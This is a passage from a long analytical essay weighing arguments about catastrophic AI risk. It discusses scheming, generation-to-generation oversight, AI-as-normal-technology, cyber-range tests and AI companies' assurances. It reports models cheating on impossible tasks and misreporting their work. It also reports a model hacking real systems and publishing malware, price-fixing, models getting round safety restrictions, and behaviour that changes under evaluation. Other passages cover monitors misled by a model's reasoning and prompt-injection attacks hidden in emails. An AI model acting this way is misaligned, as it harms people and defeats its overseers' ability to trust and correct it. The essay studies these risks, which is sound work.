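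Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can learn bad solutions by deliberately producing some that were almost perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training found a solution that got 98.5% of new examples right, although bad solutions lay close by. Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of bad solutions doesn't show how often training finds one. They argue that people who count possible schemers make the same mistake, which is to apply the principle of indifference. This principle gives every possible outcome the same probability when nobody knows of a reason to favour one.

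They also doubt that a network keeps its goal in a separate part, where the goal could be bad while everything else worked. They think an AI learns a large collection of habits for different situations, and that people call the resulting behaviour a "goal". They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Critics replied in the comments on the essay that a sensible counting argument doesn't treat all possibilities as equally likely. Training favours simple solutions, so the count should give them more weight, and the weighted count correctly predicts that networks learn to add. It gives less reason to expect that an AI will have the goals people want, because those goals are not obviously the simplest.

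Participants in that discussion also cited an experiment with a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned the wrong goal, running right and ignoring the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training levels, the AI learned to go for the coin instead.

The researchers could make that correction because they saw the AI run past the coin, but a competent schemer would pass any test it recognised as a test. Networks do well on new examples, which refutes the prediction of overfitting but is much weaker evidence against scheming, because a schemer would do well on them too.

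Belrose and Pope are right that sheer numbers are a poor reason to expect scheming. But to justify an estimate as low as 0.1%, they need positive evidence that training avoids it, and they offer only a brief case. They note that networks tend to learn behaviour that changes gradually as the input changes, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it gets the chance. They also think scheming requires chains of reasoning that would be hard to fit inside a network. Models now write out very long chains of reasoning before they act, which removes much of that difficulty.

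### Values learned from human data

Language models first learn to predict huge amounts of human writing, which is full of judgements about what is kind, cruel or fair. Pope and Belrose argue that a model therefore learns human values early, before it is capable of elaborate deception, and that later training mostly has to bring those values out.

Pessimists often point out that evolution selected people for having descendants, yet many people use contraception. Pope had already rejected this comparison with evolution in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. He thinks how a person acquires values over a lifetime is a better guide, and that AI has far more examples of human values to learn from. Marks agrees that evolution is a misleading analogy in many respects.

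*Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* objects that a model can know what people value without caring about it. Con artists, for example, understand their victims very well. Marks adds that people learn to care about one another partly because they live among equals whose cooperation they need. Advanced AIs may deal mostly with other AIs, and if the same process works on them, they could learn to care about each other instead of people.

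Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that an AI's values need not match ours exactly. People's values differ too, and most of us don't regard a future shaped by someone else's slightly different values as a catastrophe. An AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse. Grace also considers the popular claim that human values are fragile, so that leaving out just one, such as the dislike of boredom, would ruin the future. She replies that one could equally call faces fragile, because a face without a nose looks terrible, yet image generators that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. By this reasoning, an AI that learned human values from examples would be less likely to miss the dislike of boredom than a philosopher listing values from memory.

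Grace allows for one big exception, a "schemer", meaning an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its developers want. A schemer's real values could be almost anything, so her argument about small differences helps only if training doesn't produce schemers.

Another weakness is that a learned standard can work well on ordinary plans but go badly wrong once a system searches hard for whatever scores best, and image generators don't normally search for the most extreme face they can find. In an example from Belrose and Pope, a hospital system generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If it considers enough plans, it will eventually choose something absurd, such as cleaning the operating room over and over and never operating. The example supports Belrose and Pope's argument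 that a powerful search for high scores needn't lead to scheming, but it also shows how such a search can exploit flaws in a learned standard.

### Systems unlike today's

Much of this optimism comes from the fact that language models imitate people. *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* argues that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an AI that accurately imitates humans is very unlikely to do so either. It adds that other types of AI do deserve concern. Developers now also train their models heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task and can lead it to discover methods that no human would use.

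Byrnes expects the most powerful AI to be more like a brain, and to go on learning for as long as people use it. Developers would then learn less from tests before release, because the AI would change afterwards. He compares such an AI to the founder of a new company, who must keep learning new things. If AI continues to resemble today's language models, he finds many of Pope and Belrose's arguments plausible, along with many of the pessimists' arguments. He is bothered that people building very different systems read Pope and Belrose's essay as evidence that their own work is safe.

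Belrose thinks her arguments apply to almost any AI that developers train by directly adjusting its weights, not only to language models. She also thinks testers can let an AI learn in various settings and see what happens. That would help with gradual changes the testers can anticipate, but less with an AI that does thousands of different jobs for years, in situations no tester thought of.

### How strongly would an AI pursue its goals?

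The usual argument for disaster assumes an AI that pursues its goal relentlessly and so wants control of everything that might be useful. Grace thinks AI could be valuable without being like this. A household robot could tidy up by following a huge number of rules for each room, without ever trying to improve itself or gain more resources. An AI could help make Walmart profitable by behaving as a good manager would, without wanting to manipulate people's minds to increase profits. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways, and buyers of AI may have the same preference.

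Byrnes replies that some people will want a relentless AI. They badly want to win wars, make money or become famous, and will conclude that an AI that pursues the same goal just as hard is the best way to achieve it. Others will build one to see what happens. He would therefore remain pessimistic even if Pope and Belrose were right that an easy technical method of control exists, because the method would only work on AIs whose developers use it.

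Grace also doesn't think that intelligence alone would necessarily be enough for an AI to take over. People dominate other animals largely because they share knowledge among many people and across generations, so a machine that outthinks any one person wouldn't automatically beat humanity. Ordinary institutions might also hinder it.

Geoffrey Hinton became more worried about AI for a closely related reason. When he left Google in 2023, he said he had once expected AI smarter than people to be at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. He changed his mind partly because digital systems share knowledge so easily. Thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and pool it almost at once, while people have to teach one another slowly. If humans became powerful by sharing knowledge, AI could end up with more shared knowledge than humans have.

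### Using each generation to oversee the next

People won't be able to check all the work of an AI much cleverer than they are, so Pope and Belrose propose using AI to help. If people can control one generation of AI, that generation can help them control the next, and so on up to very high levels of ability.

Greenblatt thinks this works if each generation really shares its overseers' goals and can make sure that its successor does too. Developers might fall short of that but still monitor an untrustworthy AI closely enough for it to do useful work without being able to cause a catastrophe. That would be valuable, but it wouldn't carry over to the next generation. An AI that behaves only because people are watching can't be relied on to help monitor its successor, especially on tasks that people find very hard to check.

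Even in the better case, small failures accumulate. Suppose there are ten handovers from one generation to the next, and each succeeds or fails independently. To keep the total risk below 1%, each handover has to succeed about 99.9% of the time. If each succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is nearly 10%.

Greenblatt expected AI at roughly human level to speed up safety research enormously, because it would be cheap and fast and developers could run many copies. But he thought safety might require the equivalent of the 300 best researchers working for 500 years, and AI would also speed up the development of dangerous systems. He was somewhat optimistic that there would be enough time if developers could delay by one to three years at a critical point. On the default path, he put the risk of catastrophic misalignment from AIs with exactly human abilities at around 15%,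 because companies would run so many of them so fast. Marks also saw reasonable hope that each generation of AI could help make the next one safe, but not enough to justify a risk below 1% without a concrete plan. He guessed that this was his biggest disagreement with Pope and Belrose.

### What tests of recent models have found

The founders of the AI company Mechanize argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that pessimists offer no testable theory to support their prediction that AI will have alien goals. Tests can at least show whether today's models misbehave, and whether more capable models misbehave less.

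Results like these made Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an AI safety researcher, steadily more optimistic. In *Alignment will happen by default* (2025), he writes that he had expected reinforcement learning to produce much more cheating than it has. As models became cleverer, they mostly got better at doing what their developers wanted. In one experiment, a model acting as a stock trader made illegal trades under pressure from its managers, but almost never did so when clearly instructed not to. In another, researchers trained a model using a lie detector that reads the model's internal activity, and its rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%. He also thought models were not yet clever enough to hide a plot in their written reasoning, and nobody had caught one plotting to take over the world.

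One reader challenged Garriga-Alonso by pointing out that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, cheated on 35% of a set of impossible programming tasks, even though its instructions were to report any task that couldn't be done. Another reader showed him a conversation in which a model had invented quotations from a document it couldn't read. Garriga-Alonso called this "a bit of an update". He later retracted a remark about insider trading as "naive, perhaps like the rest of the post".

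Anthropic's own reports give some support to the idea that more capable models are better aligned, meaning that their behaviour more closely matches their developer's intentions. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures, and its more capable Opus and Mythos models better still. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) highlights one of the largest improvements, a fall in the rate of dishonest summaries that models give of their own programming work, from 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6 to 4.6% for Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards.

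A model that behaves better on average can still pose more risk if it is also more capable, because it can do more damage when it misbehaves. If it misbehaves a tenth as often but does twenty times as much harm each time, the expected harm doubles. Anthropic described an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, as the best aligned it had released by a wide margin, and also as probably the one that posed the most risk from misalignment.

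The improvement hasn't been steady either. Andon Labs, which tests AI models in simulated businesses, found that Fable 5 fixed prices with competitors in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for the older Opus 4.8, according to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price-fixing in AI safety tests*. With only 12 runs each, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally inclined to fix prices.

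A more serious case came from tests of hacking ability. Anthropic told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. In four incidents, models broke into real systems or otherwise attacked them. Mythos 5 published malware in a public repository, and 15 computers installed it. The model then used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company's database.

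Anthropic at first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that everything around them was simulated. It later withdrew that interpretation. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 episode with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

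This episode partly supports both sides. The researchers could return to any moment in the model's work, change what it saw and run it again, which is the kind of experiment that Pope and Belrose said people can't do on a human. The researchers found no goal beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between copies and no attempt to hide anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

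But Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe, and in June it had rated Mythos 5 about level with Opus 4.8 on alignment. Having the model explain itself in ordinary language, one of the safeguards Belrose proposed, didn't help here. Anthropic found that an AI monitor reading the model's reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing was real. This is a small example of one AI failing to oversee another, although newer monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught these behaviours. Mythos 5 also looked for strange new ways to reach its goal, even though the goal was only to finish an exercise. Grace's weakly goal-directed systems wouldn't do that.

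Newer models did better in a simulated re-creation of the incident, but they also seem to let the suspicion that they are being tested affect their choices more often:

| Behaviour | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action in the re-creation | Mythos 5: about 80% of runs | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1: about 30% |
| Awareness of being tested affects a choice | Opus 5: 32% of transcripts | Mythos 5.2: 43% |

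The second row comes from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, in which cheema (2026) complains that the company reports how often evaluation awareness occurs but gives little idea of how it changes the model's behaviour. This awareness makes the first row hard to interpret. The later models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% could overstate what they would do on the real internet. But a model that suspects a test might also behave better than it otherwise would, which would make the published rates of misconduct too low.

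Ordinary use is a better guide than tests, provided that monitoring catches what goes wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model worked around safety restrictions, or started helper programs with permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. It did so to finish the user's task, and the monitors found no long-term deception. Such cases are rare for a single user, though perhaps not for a company that handles billions of responses. The monitors might also have missed some, because the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at completing a secret side task without detection. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the hacking incidents.

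Results for one company's models may not apply to another's. In tests that the security firm Gray Swan ran and Anthropic published in the same document, attackers hid instructions in material that a model would read, such as an email. Given 15 attempts, they succeeded 1% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the rest. The comparison is rough because safeguards differed between the models, but it fits Byrnes's worry that some developers will control their AI much worse than others, even when better methods exist.

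So far, models that misbehave have mostly been trying too hard to finish the job, and researchers have not found them pursuing secret goals of their own. This evidence favours Pope and Belrose on an important point, but it is much less informative about AI clever enough to hide such goals, which is where Marks expected trouble to start. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its own analysis that a model's abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale.

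## Would slow adoption and ordinary institutions stop a catastrophe?

An AI with dangerous goals can do little harm unless it can reach money, machines, networks or people who will act on its advice. If society is slow to give AI that access and quick to take it away, the risk could be low even if training sometimes goes wrong. Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made the best-known case for this in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They call AI "normal" because they think it is comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the world over decades while people stayed in charge.

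Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and people adopting those products. They think AI's benefits and harms come mostly from adoption, so a sudden advance in a laboratory would change little by itself. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit from it.

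Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier examined about 50 uses of software that makes predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A more modern tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

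They also expect careless companies to lose out in the market. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media went differently, because it's much harder to trace a social harm to a product than a crash to a car. Cars also crash often enough for buyers and regulators to learn which companies are careless, but they would have no earlier failures to learn from if a single one killed millions.

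Narayanan and Kapoor's last line of defence works whatever the AI intends. They want systems throughout the economy to give an AI only the access its task requires, stop automatically when something looks wrong, and make actions reversible. Similarly, a bank that limits how much any one employee can transfer has some protection against theft, mistakes and a malfunctioning AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on spam filters and secure browsers to stop fraudulent emails, because a model that writes a persuasive email often can't know whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster.

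"AI as Normal Technology" presents its forecast as the median outcome and attaches no probabilities to it. Someone could agree that AI will most likely turn out to be normal and still see a 5% chance of catastrophe. The paper also leaves out military AI, which it describes as a real concern that needs its own analysis.

### The paperclip machine

In a famous thought experiment, people tell a powerful AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it seizes the world's resources to do so, including those that people need to survive. Narayanan and Kapoor question how such an AI would become that powerful, because one that took orders so literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with a large one. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign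 it.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the essay, gives a counterexample. In July 2025 the company behind Grok, a chatbot on the social network X, told it to avoid political correctness, and it began calling itself "MechaHitler". The company took it down briefly, and after it returned, millions of people went on asking it factual questions. The company did intervene, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, but only after a system that took its instructions too literally had reached a huge audience.

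The shop test is also much less useful against a schemer, which would behave well while its owners were watching. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this kind of deception as an engineering problem, and would rely on outside defences if developers failed to catch it.

OpenAI went through this cycle of failure and redesign in 2026. After its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the public product, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. But Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in September that, in its own simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software or services they get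 from someone else.

Those models were also taking tests rather than working for customers, which counts against the claim that harm comes with deployment. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, OpenAI and Meta, as well as Anthropic's, reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. None of these incidents was close to a catastrophe, but they show that an AI can reach real systems before anyone trusts it with a job.

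### The boldest adopters

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor studied the wrong adopters, and argues that the most aggressive users will set the pace. A hospital that wanted a prediction tool in the 2010s needed committees, a large budget and training sessions, but a doctor who wants to use a chatbot just opens one. In one survey, 76% of doctors said they had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

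These surveys count a doctor as using AI if she asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan for obvious problems, which is very different from letting it prescribe. Narayanan and Kapoor note that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Both sides can be right about the numbers. Average use is the better guide to wages and jobs, but a disaster may depend on the most reckless user. If nine armies keep AI away from their weapons and a tenth doesn't, the tenth could still cause a disaster.

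The AI Futures Project considers AI companies, governments and the military the most important users. AI companies are lightly regulated, know how to use their own models and can start using a new one at once. METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress supports this. Slow adoption in hospitals does not delay that progress. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that better methods are harmless until somebody deploys them, but a company that lets AI write its code and run its experiments has already deployed that AI in a sensitive setting.

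The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. The US Defense Department signed $800 million of contracts with four AI companies in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI, but militaries are among the institutions most likely to accept a dangerous system because a rival might get it first.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, and named the speed of adoption as something to watch. Personal agents, which act for a user rather than only answering questions, are now a good test. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's Muse agent in a month and a half. OpenAI's rival agents can send email and buy things through whatever accounts the user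 connects. Zuckerberg's figure doesn't show how much access people gave Muse, and the stakes of a task like ordering groceries are low. Still, millions of people were willing to try an agent within weeks, before it had a long record of good behaviour.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves worried about a single agent that controls almost every consumer device and could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. Popular agents from a few companies bring that situation closer.

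Their economic forecast has held up better. When they returned to the subject in May 2026, American growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in some jobs that had looked vulnerable to AI.

### Forecasting and persuasion

Ordinary institutions will find AI easier to control if it never becomes much more capable than people using AI tools. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to be true of most real-world tasks, because much of what happens is too random for anyone to predict. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters for safety because an AI that could persuade anyone to do anything could persuade the people guarding it to lift its restrictions.

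The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit would be at the human level. In 1980, professional pundits would have seemed the best possible forecasters, but researchers have since found superforecasters and then better ways to combine their forecasts. Still, it concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example, because people may already be fairly close to the limit there.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far. By about May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that language models beat the median member of the public but were still roughly 20% behind superforecasters. It projected that the models would match superforecasters by mid-2027. AI progress has sped up since, so this may happen sooner, but it would still be consistent with the prediction, which would be wrong only if AI clearly beat teams of trained forecasters.

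The evidence on persuasion is harder to interpret. In a controlled experiment published in 2025, GPT-4, given some personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-to-one debates. But the human debaters weren't trained persuaders, and nobody lost anything by changing their mind. Narayanan and Kapoor had criticised an earlier test because its subjects stood to lose at most a £20 bonus. In December 2025, *Science* published large experiments by AISI on what makes chatbots persuasive, but changing someone's opinion is much easier than getting them to hand over a password.

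An AI may need to be only as persuasive as a competent con artist. If it can talk to a million people at once, it needs only a few of them to agree.

### Checkpoints and human frailty

According to what Swoboda and colleagues call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, people could intervene at every step before a superintelligence was able to destroy humanity. They would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues treat Steven Pinker's answer to the idea of an all-powerful, tamper-proof doomsday computer, "don't build one," as the shortest version of the argument. Supporters add that an AI would need people to supply its power and chips, much as people need plants to supply oxygen, and so would have reason to keep people alive.

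Swoboda and colleagues think most of these checkpoints would fail once a superintelligence existed. It could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons facilities and keep copies of itself in many places. Power grids and banks could also come to depend on it so heavily that switching it off would itself be a disaster. They see more promise in the checkpoint that comes before anyone builds a superintelligence, but it requires people to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop. When an open letter in 2023 asked for a six-month pause, no leading AI company agreed to one.

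Their objection to the later checkpoints relies heavily on defining superintelligence as AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly everything, which probably includes avoiding shutdown. This doesn't show that the first dangerous AI will be that capable, and people might well catch a weaker one. But even a sound argument for checkpoints shows only that people could intervene, and the probability of catastrophe depends on whether they check and then do so.

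Swoboda and colleagues also examine the Argument from Human Frailty, according to which AI threatens humanity only in combination with ordinary human failings, such as careless design, gullible use, weak regulation and malice. We already have good reasons to reduce those failings, and doing so would reduce the risk from AI too. On this view, there is little need to spend much on studying how a superintelligence might take over.

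Swoboda and colleagues doubt that human failings are always to blame. Researchers working separately might each behave sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous when combined. If a defender of the argument calls this a collective failing, then every technological disaster counts as human frailty, and the argument gives no guidance on what to fix. Finding out which failings matter may also require studying how a takeover could happen. They add that some failings may be incurable, since people have had strong reasons to overcome greed and carelessness for several thousand years and have made slow progress.

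The argument is more useful as advice about what to fund. Rules that require companies to report accidents, or to pay for the damage they cause, would help whether or not superintelligence arrives.

### Would the defences hold?

The AI Futures Project accepts that access limits and monitoring are valuable while AI is close to the human level, but thinks they might fail later. It cites the computer scientist James Mickens, who jokingly divided all attackers into Mossad and not-Mossad. A good password and caution with email will protect you from ordinary criminals, but nothing will protect you from Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, if it really wants your data. Spy agencies have excellent computer security and still worry about whether their own staff are loyal. For the same reason, the group would rather not have a superintelligence as an enemy at all. It adds that stronger AI defences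 won't help if the defending AI is misaligned too.

How far this analogy applies depends on how well AI does against good defences. AISI tested that with Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design and build. Earlier AISI networks contained a deliberate weak route for the models to find, but this one didn't. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. Each model started on a computer that was connected to the network but had no login details, and had to gain control of the company's research systems. Nobody told it how. The results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

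| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer." In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a small, weakly defended AISI network, though AISI reported that it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

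Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the test conditions helped the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Some Windows password protections were also off because they worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. A router setup mistake let the models pose as computers inside the network and skip a stage of the attack. The network was also much smaller than most real ones and used no cloud services. A real company might be easier to break into in other respects, though, because the test network had no careless employees to trick and no forgotten old machines to exploit.

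The condition that matters most to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that the network had no security staff and no AI to respond to an intrusion, only automated protection on its computers. Their argument relies on several layers of defence, including people who notice when something is wrong, and 15 hours might be long enough for a good team to notice. The result shows that careful design may not be enough without such a team, but not that a well-staffed company would have failed to stop the intrusion.

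Other tests have found clear limits. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 39% of the challenges rated "Hard", which involved real software and hardware, but solved none of those rated "Elite". Even a successful break-in at a company would fall far short of killing a tenth of humanity.

Real attacks provide evidence for both sides. In September, software makers were issuing security updates at record rates, and experts hadn't yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since familiar precautions would presumably have stopped many of the attacks. But many organisations still hadn't taken those precautions, despite knowing about them for years.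 In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" and warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

Defenders may not have long to catch up. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards, were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If that gap holds, criminals could have an open-weight model that hacks as well between about March and June 2027. However, AISI warned that the figure doesn't predict whether open models will match the biggest recent advances.

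### What Narayanan and Kapoor said in May 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to these questions seven months before the AISI result, in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of AI and jobs but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary government action.

They stated plainly that an attacker doesn't have to wait while organisations slowly adopt technology. Slow adoption therefore offers little protection against misuse. The risk of misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. They had treated misuse separately in 2025 too, so this is more a clarification than a retreat, but it does mean that slow adoption is not a general reassurance about AI.

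Kapoor and Narayanan also wrote that the transition won't be smooth by default, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. They still expected defenders to cope in the end. Automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and defenders have gained a lot from them because they know their own systems best. The comparison with those tools has looked weaker since December, because they find flaws for people to use or fix, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra planned and carried out a whole break-in.

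Their main policy remained resilience, the capacity of a society to limit and absorb harm. They thought restricting access to powerful models might help for a few months at most, because the techniques for building AI are widely known and rivals catch up quickly. For biological attacks, they proposed screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, since an attacker needs supplies, equipment and practical skill as well as information. These defences matter most for a catastrophe that kills a large share of humanity, because deaths in a pandemic can't be reversed the way a company can restore its data from a backup after a cyberattack.

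Most of what they recommend is safety work, including security, monitoring, audits and protection for researchers who look for flaws. They want governments to invest heavily in it, and they called the American government's efforts so far "underwhelming". Anyone who cites them as a reason to spend less on safety therefore relies on defences that they think governments have not yet funded.

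## Do AI companies' assurances give grounds for worrying less?

Most of what the public knows about the newest AI models comes from the companies that build and sell them, and those companies often say the danger is under control. They know their models better than anyone else, so their assurances are some evidence. But they also want to attract customers and satisfy regulators, which gives them a reason to understate the danger.

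AI companies sometimes dismiss the danger and sometimes give a general assurance that they take safety seriously. In a few cases, they make a specific claim about the size of a risk and publish the evidence for it.

In October 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity was "complete B.S." His main reason was that language models were in important ways less intelligent than a cat, with little ability to plan or to understand the physical world. That argument is worth considering whoever makes it, but it concerns the models of 2024, and his position at Meta adds little to it.

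*Hello World*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, includes a typical general assurance: "OpenAI is deeply committed to safety". This may be sincere, but a commitment to preventing a catastrophe doesn't show that one is unlikely.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the argument with two reviews, one internal and one by METR, so a reader who disagreed could say which step was wrong.

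### OpenAI on safety and alignment

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a web page from early 2025, is long and thoughtful but gives no estimate of the risk. OpenAI writes that it once expected AGI to arrive in a single sudden step. On that view, the best preparation was to treat weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it initially held back GPT-2, an early language model. It now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It argues that developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe, so releasing products helps safety, an approach it calls "iterative deployment".

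MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* is a detailed criticism by one author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. It calls OpenAI's account of the pace of change confusing. Forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the trend they would have extrapolated from past data, and a continuous trend can still be extremely fast. OpenAI itself expects a world "more different from today's world than today's is from the 1500s", with the change beginning within a few years. Iterative deployment only works if developers learn the lessons of one model before the next becomes dangerous, and even continuous progress may be too fast to leave them enough time.

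The MIRI author also objects to how OpenAI uses uncertainty. OpenAI's first principle is "embracing uncertainty", by which it means learning from real use "rather than just theoretical principles". The author thinks if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, a company should wait until it knows how to prevent that. Other industries have used uncertainty as a reason to carry on. Tobacco companies told smokers in a 1954 advertisement that numerous scientists questioned the statistics on lung cancer. Mobil wrote in 1997 about the causes of global warming, "We just don't have this information today."

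The comparison is only partly fair. The tobacco companies used uncertainty to suggest that their product might be harmless, but OpenAI lists harms up to and including "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". It also warns against assuming that current training methods will produce aligned AI. The MIRI author reads OpenAI as saying that only building more powerful models can provide meaningful evidence, but OpenAI also mentions testing models in secure environments with restricted capabilities. Still, in all three cases the company keeps selling its product while it waits for better information.

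A stronger criticism is that OpenAI leaves out problems it had admitted before. As an example of a safety method that improves with AI, it cites its June 2022 research on using AI-written criticism to help people notice flaws. A year after publishing that research, OpenAI announced that people would be unable to reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves, and so "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence". The 2025 page doesn't include that warning.

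OpenAI likewise recommends remote monitoring, secure containment and reliable fail-safes for AI that acts on its own. Sam Altman, now its chief executive, discussed similar measures in 2015, including keeping AI on computers with no network connection. He doubted they would prevent anything except accidents, because "humans will always be the weak link in the strategy". OpenAI doesn't explain the change of view here, so readers can't tell whether it has solved these problems or just stopped mentioning them.

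The MIRI author's last major objection is that OpenAI should have to show that its product will not kill everyone, rather than critics having to show that it will. OpenAI believes that more intelligent AI can help align superintelligence, but admits that "it's not yet proven". Nobody knows how capable an AI must be to solve that problem, or how capable it must be to cause a catastrophe. If AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe first, the plan could fail before AI is capable enough to carry it out.

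Regulators already require the developers of new medicines and aircraft to show that their products are safe. But nobody can prove in advance that a superintelligence would be safe, so demanding proof amounts to a ban, at least for now. A company could meet a weaker demand by stating what evidence would make it stop. OpenAI writes that new evidence "could cause us to update our approach", and that a model's risks might one day be unacceptable. For anything more definite, it refers readers to its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs.

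The page also describes OpenAI's plan to stack several defences, so that all of them would have to fail before anything went wrong. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a single attack could defeat them all. If four defences each miss 10% of attacks independently, only 1 attack in 10,000 gets through. But if 1 attack in 100 comes from an AI clever enough to defeat all four, at least 1 in 100 gets through, however well the defences handle the rest.

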